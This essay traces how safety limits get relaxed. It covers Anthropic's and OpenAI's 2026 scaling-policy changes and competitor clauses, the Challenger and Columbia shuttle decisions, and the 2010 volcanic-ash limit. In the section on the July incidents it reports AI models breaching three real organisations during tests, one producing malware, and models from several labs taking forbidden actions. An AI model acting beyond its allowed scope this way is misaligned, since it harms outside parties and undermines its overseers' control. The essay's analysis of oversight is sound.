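Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It considered keeping the promise and defining ASL-4 so loosely that any model would comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found a loose definition much harder to notice than an openly rewritten promise.

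### Objections to the new policy

The promise was meant to hold under pressure, including pressure from competitors. If a competitor's progress releases a developer from its promise, the promise binds only when the developer gives up little by keeping it. Anthropic made the commitment in 2023 even though it already had competitors.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from the end of 2026, raises a related objection. It describes an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, which the blogger had called "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. The second situation in Anthropic's appendix has the same weakness, since a single careless developer is enough to cancel the commitment. A graded promise, such as keeping strong safeguards as long as most competitors do, would still hold if one competitor refused.

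In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the benefit that is supposed to make up for all this. Anthropic wants to stay near the front so that it can draw other companies towards better practices, which it calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to build the most capable systems also induces others to race, and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a careful developer at the front may add as much danger as its example removes.

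Other critics doubt that these frameworks bind companies much. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) used affordance analysis, which here means classifying actions by whether a policy demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses them. They found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks, encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

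We can ask the same question of Anthropic's version 3.0. It requires reports, reviews and a public roadmap, as well as a delay in the two situations described above. Beyond that, it places almost no limits on going ahead. But this method only covers what a company has written, not how it behaves. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though its framework gave the chief executive the final say.

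### OpenAI's competitor clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a narrower version of the same exception. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may adjust only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

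This is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, under which a competitor only had to be about to cross a threshold. It is also stricter than version 3.0, under which no competitor has to have done anything, because Anthropic no longer promises the full safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given themselves permission to respond to a careless competitor, but neither has publicly claimed to have met one. OpenAI seems never to have invoked its clause, even to clear Astra. It would have to announce any use of the clause, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had still not arisen.

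### Marginal risk: a worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A careless company releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, which creates a 10 per cent chance of serious harm each year. Five other developers have similar models. Each adds almost nothing to the risk if it uses full safeguards, but 2 percentage points if it uses cheaper ones.

The first of the five developers considers switching to the cheaper safeguards, which would raise the world's risk from 10 per cent to 12 per cent. Five sixths of the total would still come from others. The developer concludes that its own contribution is small and switches, and the other four then reason the same way.

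| Developers that have switched | Yearly chance of serious harm | Latest switch, compared with the risk already there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – |
| One | 12% | 20% more |
| Two | 14% | 17% more |
| Three | 16% | 14% more |
| Four | 18% | 13% more |
| Five | 20% | 11% more |

The risk has doubled, although no developer added more than 2 points. (Simple addition slightly overstates the total, because two harms could happen in the same year. If the risks are independent, the total is about 18.6 per cent.) The argument also becomes more persuasive as the risk rises, because the fifth developer to switch compares its 2 points with a higher total than the first did.

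An extra 2 percentage points of risk is small compared with 10 per cent. But if the serious harm would kill a thousand people, it means 20 more expected deaths a year, and few companies would say that a product with that effect adds little risk.

OpenAI's conditions would not clearly prevent this outcome. All five developers have better safeguards than the careless company, so they all meet the condition of staying more protective. The remaining question is whether 2 points counts as a meaningful increase, and OpenAI gives no figure. Each developer could decide that it doesn't, if it measures only the risk added by its own step. The clause would work better if OpenAI measured the increase from a fixed starting point, such as the risk before any developer relaxed its limits.

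A developer that switches has a serious reply. If the other four have switched and the fifth developer holds out, it keeps the risk at 18 per cent instead of 20, which is a small reduction for a company that may lose its customers and its best researchers as a result. The reduction may be even smaller, because attackers it turns away can use one of the other models. If half of them do, holding out lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point.

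Anthropic also argues that a careful developer could make others safer by keeping up with them. Suppose it could persuade the careless company to adopt some safeguards, and that these cut the company's risk from 10 per cent to 7. If only the careful developer has relaxed its limits, the total is now 9 per cent. That is lower than if it had stopped and left the careless company alone, so on these numbers it was right to carry on.

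So the case depends on how much influence a developer gains by staying in the race, and the evidence on that is thin. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. But Anthropic had this influence while it was still promising to pause. Now that it has withdrawn the promise, other companies may copy the withdrawal instead.

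The example also shows why Anthropic was right to call this a collective problem. All five developers would prefer a world at 10 per cent to one at 20, but none can bring it about alone. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. Until they do, the reply justifies a developer in refusing to promise that it will halt indefinitely regardless of what others do, but not in treating each 2 points as negligible.

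### The July incidents and the pauses

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, appears to have been the latest at the start of December. Some revisions tightened the policy and others loosened it. In April the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it changed the threshold for new biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team. Now it must be able to stand in for the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold seems harder to reach, although Anthropic said the purpose was "to better track the threat model of concern".

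The July revision affected Anthropic's promise to delay, because that promise applies only to models past the threshold for automating AI research. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It did so because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but the change also means the promise would apply in fewer circumstances.

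On 30 July, three weeks after that revision, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Like OpenAI's break-in the same month, these incidents were near misses, and they showed more about how Anthropic isolated its tests than about its thresholds.

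Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments. It described these measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and has since resumed most of the work.

The policy did not require either step. Version 3.4 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for hacking. Its promises to delay depend on automated research and on what competitors are doing, so a break-in does not trigger them. In April Anthropic had clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, and by July it was writing that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but neither statement required it to.

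The old policy might not have required the pauses either, since it tied halts to capability thresholds and their associated safeguards. But in version 2.2 Anthropic had promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for incidents, including pauses in training and severe vulnerabilities in released models. Version 3.0 has no such commitment. When the incidents happened, the policy had no rules for stopping or resuming. Anthropic could therefore choose its own conditions for resuming and change them without revising the policy.

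This is good evidence against the most cynical reading of the February change. Anthropic stopped some of its work when something went wrong, even though it had removed its general obligation to stop. But the pauses were limited, and training as a whole continued. They are weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required a long halt while a competitor was catching up, which is the case the old promise was for.

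The argument from competitors assumes that a developer can tell that it is one of the careful ones, and the incidents also weaken this assumption. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* notes that since July Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported models taking unplanned or forbidden actions in tests. In the worked example, each developer knew that it would add 2 points to the risk. A real developer has to estimate the figure and has an incentive to estimate low. If the true figure were 4, five developers would raise the risk from 10 to 30 per cent while each believed it was adding 2 points.

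### The November delay

In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The decision is hard to reconcile with the February argument. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident had led to the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

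At the same time, he announced that Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new advanced models and wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company acted alone, although a few months earlier it had argued that a developer who stops alone may only leave the field to others.

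The two positions are compatible up to a point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a six-week delay doesn't take a company out of the race. But the delay does suggest that Anthropic had options between an unlimited promise and none. It could have kept a promise to delay for a fixed period, such as six weeks, whatever its competitors were doing, since it has now shown that it can withstand such a delay.

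It is disputed how much the delay harmed Anthropic. The Tech Trenches post notes that Anthropic had released new versions of its main models on 9 November, so the delay affected a training run that customers could not see. Nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The blogger accepts that some delay was real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The company's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

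Anthropic has published a plan to review its progress in January and extend this pause if it is not satisfied. Under its 2025 rule, training could resume once the company had implemented the ASL-3 security standard and established that it was sufficient. Anthropic decides whether the condition is met in both cases, but in 2025 an outsider could at least have looked up the standard. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time.

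## NASA's space shuttle: damage accepted flight by flight

It is too early to know how the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 will turn out, but we know how NASA's decisions about the space shuttle did. Over about four years, shuttle managers accepted more and more damage to seals that were supposed to suffer none. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, published enough memos, test results and interviews for us to trace the relaxation almost decision by decision.

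### The joint and its seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was a steel tube that workers assembled from segments at the launch site. At every joint between these segments, called a field joint, the rim of one segment fit into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings ran around the tube to seal the gap. Putty on the inner side kept the flame away from the rubber. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to press the first ring, the primary, into the gap, and the secondary ring was a backup. Another pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle.

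Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had calculated that the pressure of a firing motor would close the joint more tightly. In 1977 it tested this by filling a casing with water at one and a half times that pressure. The metal bent the other way and the gap opened. The result alarmed engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and a memo he drafted in January 1978 warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". Thiokol did not think the test proved there was a serious problem, and the basic design was kept.

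If the gap opened far enough, the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal, leaving no backup. Marshall's managers accepted this in December 1982 and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. But NASA required such a system to be able to survive a failure, so headquarters approved a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle officials later said that NASA had approved it so that the flight could go ahead, although the man who signed it denied this. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and readiness reviews continued to cite it as a reason to fly.

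### How damage became a tolerance

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. It did so on the second flight.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why NASA flew again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion of 0.053 inch on a primary ring in a field joint | The next flight's readiness review did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Predicted erosion was less than a ring had survived on the bench |
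| January 1985 | Soot past primary rings in both boosters, and heat damage to a secondary ring, after the coldest launch so far | Exposure was brief and there was a second ring |
| 29 April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring that had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and erosion of the secondary | A stronger leak test would catch faulty seals |

The 1984 decision, which relied on bench tests, set the pattern for later ones. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated damage had still held the pressure in the laboratory. Marshall's problem report therefore concluded that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". The tolerance rose from zero to 0.090 inch, with a margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, so the margin looked larger.

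Meanwhile, NASA's leak test was making the damage more likely. Technicians checked each joint by forcing air between the rings, but at low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and at ignition the holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint rose, the share of flights with damage there went from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA said they had known of the connection. They had accepted more erosion in exchange for greater confidence that the rings were seated properly.

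NASA should have abandoned this reasoning after the flight of 29 April 1985. The primary ring lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum, because it failed to seal and the calculation had assumed it would. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint in July. By Marshall's definition, the constraint blocked every launch until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to believe it would not recur on the next flight.

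Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that the constraint required him to examine the latest data before each flight and check that the damage was still within past experience. It therefore led to repeated reviews instead of stopping launches. The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle, it was suspect for the field joints as well.

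NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, one level above Marshall, but nobody did. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to have the problem closed in the tracking system, although it was still looking for a repair. When asked why, the engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff entered the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it Challenger flew five days later with no record of a waiver or of a constraint that needed one.

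### Feynman's objection to the margin

The physicist Richard Feynman, who also sat on the Commission, attacked the claimed margins in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had spoken of "a safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load without damage. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so partial erosion was a sign that something was wrong and could not be used to measure how safe they were.

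Engineers often accept some damage. Aircraft can fly safely with small cracks if the ground crew knows how fast they grow. Feynman acknowledged this, noting that American aviation regulators were considering such a rule for engines, provided that the analysis used known models and thoroughly tested materials. He objected that nobody understood what determined the depth of the rings' erosion, which varied from flight to flight and joint to joint. Thiokol's model was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some measurements were twice what the curve predicted. On that basis alone, a prediction of 0.090 inch was compatible with actual erosion of 0.180 inch, well beyond anything the rings had survived in bench tests.

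Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines, which shared no parts with the boosters. NASA originally certified a component for a given time only if two samples had run twice that long without failing, and aviation practice counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit, which removed the factor of two. Later, officials argued for changing the definition of failure instead of the limit, so that only a broken blade would count. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but he doubted that NASA knew they did.

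### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Cold rubber is stiff and slow to follow moving metal. In tests the previous year, a ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it at 50°F when the test ended after ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. That evening, Thiokol advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any previous shuttle flight.

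George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer argued for it. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching.

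Lund explained to the Commission that in earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove it because Boisjoly had evidence that the cold would make the seal worse, but no figures for how much worse.

This reversal of the burden of proof mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. Missing data prevent a launch if the contractor has to show that it is safe, but not if the engineers have to show that it is unsafe. Here the data were missing partly because the shuttle had never flown in such cold, which was the engineers' reason for objecting.

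Mulloy's questions were reasonable in themselves. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause, and a limit proposed at the last minute deserves scrutiny. But the managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage to the field joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above.

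An older temperature limit did not help either. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. On that reading, no waiver was necessary. McDonald called the reading "asinine" because such a large mass of propellant would stay warm for hours however cold the seals became.

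The dispute did not reach the officials responsible for the launch. Late that night Mulloy told the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but not about the argument over the seals. The Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. At liftoff the temperature was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The joint that failed was a field joint, a type that Mulloy's constraint did not cover.

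### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than a crime. She had begun by treating it as a case of organisational misconduct, in which managers broke rules under pressure. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that rule violations were essential to misconduct as she defined it, but the archives led her to believe that NASA had largely followed its own procedures.

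Vaughan's explanation was the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find damage that the design did not predict. They can inspect the O-rings only after a flight, so they study the damage, make a repair and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The shuttle then comes back safely, which seems to confirm the judgement. When they find damage again, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design. Each step is small and has a technical argument behind it. According to a summary by PSNet (2005), an American patient-safety site, Vaughan also blamed knowledge staying in separate parts of the organisation and a culture that explained away unwelcome results.

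Unlike people who deliberately break a rule, people under normalisation believe they are complying, because their earlier decisions have changed what compliance means. Punishing rule-breakers will not prevent this, since nobody thinks they are breaking a rule. Comparing each flight with the original standard would help more. At NASA, that would have meant asking every time why the O-rings were eroding at all.

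The Commission's evidence gives reason to doubt that NASA followed its rules as closely as Vaughan suggests. Managers left the first erosion out of the next readiness review and Marshall's tracking system. They also kept a launch constraint from the office that was supposed to receive it and let an unresolved problem appear as closed. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, but they all made it easier to keep flying.

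Not everyone came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October the manager Robert Ebeling began a report on the lack of progress with the word "HELP!" The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's account substitutes culture for power, and these memos support him, because several people who understood the joint best remained worried but could not stop a launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the Commission's harsher verdict that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

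Vaughan's account seems most convincing for the period up to 1984, when even many engineers believed the erosion was under control. It explains less about the last six months, when people objected openly and their managers overruled them or failed to pass the objections on.

### Experiments on near misses

Part of Vaughan's mechanism can be tested in a laboratory. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that people judge near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In one experiment, participants assessed a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because of time pressure. They all read about the same decisions, but some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that luck had saved it from a flaw. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after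 the success.

In another experiment, students operated a simulated Mars rover day by day, with payoffs that depended on their performance. They received estimates of how badly driving in poor conditions might damage the rover's wheels. According to the experiment's published screenshots, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. The group told about near misses took more risks.

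This is not obviously irrational, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is smaller than people feared. The strength of that evidence depends on the statistics of clean runs. But Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Someone can accept the same estimate of wheel damage as before and still be more willing to drive, because driving no longer feels dangerous.

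Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and made riskier decisions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

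The soot on the rings after the cold flight of January 1985 could be read as a warning or as reassurance. Boisjoly took it as evidence that hot gas had broken through the primary seal. In its formal review, Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable", partly because the secondary ring had held. The short exercise with students shows that a lucky escape can make people bolder even without production schedules and careers at stake, but it cannot show why NASA's managers chose as they did over several years under those pressures.

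### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint after 1986, and the joint did not destroy another shuttle, but the same pattern developed with the insulating foam on the shuttle's large external fuel tank. The original specification allowed almost no debris to come off the tank during the climb. Debris struck Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found photographic evidence of lost foam on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

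Because the shuttles kept returning, NASA came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle hit one of the boosters. Managers had formally classed earlier foam losses from that spot as anomalies, but they did not do so this time. They also scheduled two more launches to take place before the analysis was due. On the second launch, in January 2003, foam from the same area hit Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

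The burden of proof was reversed again while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers wanted to know why they were necessary. Without the pictures, the engineers could not show that there was serious damage. The investigation board described the engineers as having to prove that the situation was unsafe. Vaughan worked on the investigation, and at a NASA lunch after the report appeared, a woman told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again", according to Columbia Magazine.

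### Flying with the objections on record

NASA handled the next relaxations more openly. The investigation board had listed 15 recommendations for NASA to carry out before the shuttle flew again. In the summer of 2005, an outside task group led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey reported that NASA had met 12 of them. NASA had not fully met the other three, which were to stop the tank from shedding debris, make the shuttle better able to withstand debris, and develop ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. The group said that falling short on these three did not by itself make the shuttle unsafe, and it left the decision on whether to fly to NASA.

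Discovery took off on 26 July 2005. About a pound of foam broke off a part of the tank that NASA had decided not to change, and missed the shuttle. The first unmet recommendation was meant to remove this hazard. This time NASA treated the event as a near-disaster. It stopped further launches for nearly a year and removed the long foam ramps that had shed the piece.

Smaller foam ramps remained over the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. At the readiness review in June 2006, NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both opposed launching until engineers had redesigned these ramps. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that foam might endanger the vehicle but was unlikely to kill the crew, who could inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if it was damaged, wait on the International Space Station for a rescue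 flight. He also thought a long delay would leave too little time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew could take refuge on the station. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

The 2006 decision seems different in kind from what happened before Challenger. NASA put its reasoning in writing both times, and the 1983 waiver was a signed document with a technical justification. But that waiver let managers go on assuming that the spare ring would usually work, so the risk they accepted on paper was larger than the one they believed they were taking. In 2006 Griffin heard the case against launching from the two officials responsible for making it, and he accepted the risk they described. NASA also continued to regard the ramps as a defect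 it had to fix, whereas by 1985 its managers had been calling erosion acceptable.

The refuge was just as important because it gave the crew some chance of surviving a wrong decision about the foam ramps, even though NASA might lose the shuttle. A wrong decision about the O-rings would kill the crew, since nobody could do anything about a leaking seal once a booster ignited. Rescue from the refuge was still far from certain, because the astronauts had to find the damage and a second shuttle, with the same kind of tank, had to reach them in time.

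Recording an objection doesn't make the decision right, and Discovery's safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right. A decision made openly can also become drift if managers repeat it. If NASA had flown the same ramps for years and copied the 2006 reasoning from one review to the next, O'Connor's and Scolese's objections could have become as routine as Mulloy's six waivers.

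## Volcanic ash and aircraft: the limit rewritten in April 2010

NASA's managers relaxed a standard that came from the shuttle's design, which allowed no damage to the O-rings. The standard for airlines similarly allowed no volcanic ash, but nobody had derived it from tests or engine design. When an Icelandic volcano made the rule unworkable in April 2010, regulators replaced it within a week with a limit of 2 milligrams (mg) of ash per cubic metre of air.

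### What ash does to an engine

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a ring of fixed vanes into the turbine. Volcanic ash contains a lot of glass, which melts in the heat. Some of the molten glass sticks in the narrow passages between the vanes, as Clarkson (2024), an engineer at Rolls-Royce, explains in *Jet Engines and Volcanic Ash*. The gas can't get out as easily, so pressure builds against the compressor. If the passages narrow enough, the flow of air breaks down, which engineers call a surge, and the engine can lose thrust or stop. Ash also wears away the compressor blades, which makes a surge more likely.

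Two passenger flights made the danger of volcanic ash widely known. On 24 June 1982 British Airways flight 9 flew into ash from the Indonesian volcano Galunggung, and on 15 December 1989 KLM flight 867 flew into ash from Redoubt in Alaska. Both aircraft were Boeing 747s, and both lost power in all four engines before the crews restarted them at a lower altitude.

Clarkson and Simpson, in *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*, think the engines restarted because the denser air at lower altitude got enough gas past the ash deposits on the vanes to keep the flame alight. They doubt the common explanation that the ash cooled and fell off, because photographs of engines that stopped and never restarted show that hardly any ash had come off.

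### A rule without a measured tolerance

After these failures the advice was to stay out of ash altogether. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, told airlines "regardless of ash concentration — avoid, avoid, avoid", as quoted in the CAA's *A history of ash and aviation*. (The CAA is the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's regulator.)

ICAO had not found that small amounts of ash were dangerous. The US Geological Survey wrote in 2002 that the concentration at which ash does no harm "is not known" and might never be fully determined, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. Regulators had no certification requirements for ash, so engine makers did not have to establish how much their engines could tolerate. The lack of a known safe concentration mattered little while airlines could fly around the cloud.

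In practice, the nine advisory centres that track volcanic ash worldwide still had to decide where a cloud ended, and they did so inconsistently, depending on the satellite data, the assumed strength of the eruption and the forecaster's judgement. The pilots' federation IFALPA complained about this in *Flight operations in the presence of volcanic contamination* (2011). In Europe the working limit seems to have been about 0.2 mg, since a CAA official quoted by FlightGlobal later described the new limit as ten times the old concentration.

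### Six days in April

Eyjafjallajökull began throwing out plumes of ash on 14 April 2010, and the cloud reached Scotland early the next morning. From midday, NATS, which runs British air traffic control, refused to handle flights in contaminated airspace. Other European countries imposed similar restrictions as the ash drifted over them. Airlines cancelled over 100,000 flights as a result, disrupting 10 million passengers, according to the CAA's *Report of Proceedings* (2010). Airlines lost about €1.4 billion, and airports, ground handlers and air traffic services lost another €625 million.

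From 16 April the CAA held conference calls with almost 100 organisations to find out whether aircraft could safely fly in thicker ash. CAPA's *CAA update on volcanic ash situation* (2010) reported that the closure rested on the engine makers' guidance that engines should not be exposed to any ash. This gave the makers something close to a veto over a new limit. On 18 April the makers asked for more data on likely ash levels before they would agree to any change. On 19 April they still could not all agree, although European transport ministers had already decided to divide the sky into three bands.

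At an emergency meeting at 17:30 on 20 April, the CAA's board agreed on an ash limit of 2 mg per cubic metre. British airspace reopened at 22:00, and nine engine makers publicly backed the limit.

Airspace with more than 2 mg of ash per cubic metre stayed closed. To fly in thinner ash, an airline had to assess the risks itself and write procedures to deal with them. It also had to inspect its aircraft for ash damage before and after each flight and report any ash incident, according to FlightGlobal. The new limit still sometimes kept aircraft on the ground. Airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed again when thicker ash returned between 3 and 5 May.

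Later in May, British and Irish regulators raised the ceiling to 4 mg. The CAA had been under "intense pressure" from airlines over the continuing bans, according to City AM's *Airlines adopt new ash rules*. An airline could fly in the new band, between 2 and 4 mg, only for a limited time agreed with its aircraft and engine makers. It also needed a guarantee from its engine maker that the aircraft could tolerate the ash. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that at first only Flybe, a British budget airline, had such a guarantee.

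The CAA had received no mandatory reports of damage from flying in ash concentrations below 2 mg, according to FlightGlobal. After only a few weeks of flying, this was mildly reassuring about the April limit, but it provided no evidence about concentrations as high as 4 mg.

### The evidence for 2 milligrams

Rolls-Royce had plotted known cases of engines meeting ash by concentration, in what became known as the "Safe-to-Fly" chart. The 1982 and 1989 flights were near the top, at an estimated 2,000 mg per cubic metre. Near the bottom, the evidence of safety came largely from military jets that had flown safely through desert sand. The limit of 2 mg was well below the concentrations at which engines had failed and in a range that they seemed to survive.

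Sand is an imperfect substitute for ash. Clarkson gives melting temperatures of 1,350°C to over 1,600°C for typical test sands, while volcanic ash softens between just under 900°C and 1,300°C. Sand may therefore pass straight through an engine at a temperature where ash would stick. Some natural sands melt at lower temperatures, so the comparison has some value, but it probably made ash look safer than it was.

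The week's flights provided some new evidence. KLM, Lufthansa, Air France, British Airways and Airbus flew test aircraft and found no problems. But the instrumented flights reviewed in the 19 April conference calls had found only low contamination, and an uneventful flight through very thin ash cannot show that 2 mg is safe. Five Finnish air force F-18s had flown on 15 April, and inspectors afterwards found what looked like severe ash damage in some of the engines. A research aircraft from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, also found patches of ash thick enough to endanger a flight.

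### Whether the change was legitimate

European regulators were replacing a default rule that nobody had tested, unlike NASA with the O-rings. The rule also depended on having clear air to divert to, and there was hardly any over Europe that April. The regulators claimed that flying in thin ash had been safe all along, so they were not asking passengers to accept more danger because of an emergency, as Japan would ask of radiation workers at Fukushima a year later. In June a British minister told Parliament there was "after all" a concentration consistent with safe flying, one "determined by the engine manufacturers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010).

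This argument is only partly convincing, because a limit nobody has measured may be too strict or too lax, and a strict default is most useful when nobody knows where the danger starts. The lack of a measurement is a good reason to measure, but it doesn't support choosing 2 mg over 1 mg or 5 mg. An AI developer whose first threshold was a guess would face the same difficulty in making this argument.

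The change therefore has to be justified by the evidence for the new figure and by who had to be convinced of it. The regulators did well on the second point. In April 2010, they and the airlines had to persuade the engine makers that flying was safe, and aircraft stayed grounded until the makers agreed. The night before Challenger's last flight, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers found that they had to prove the launch was unsafe.

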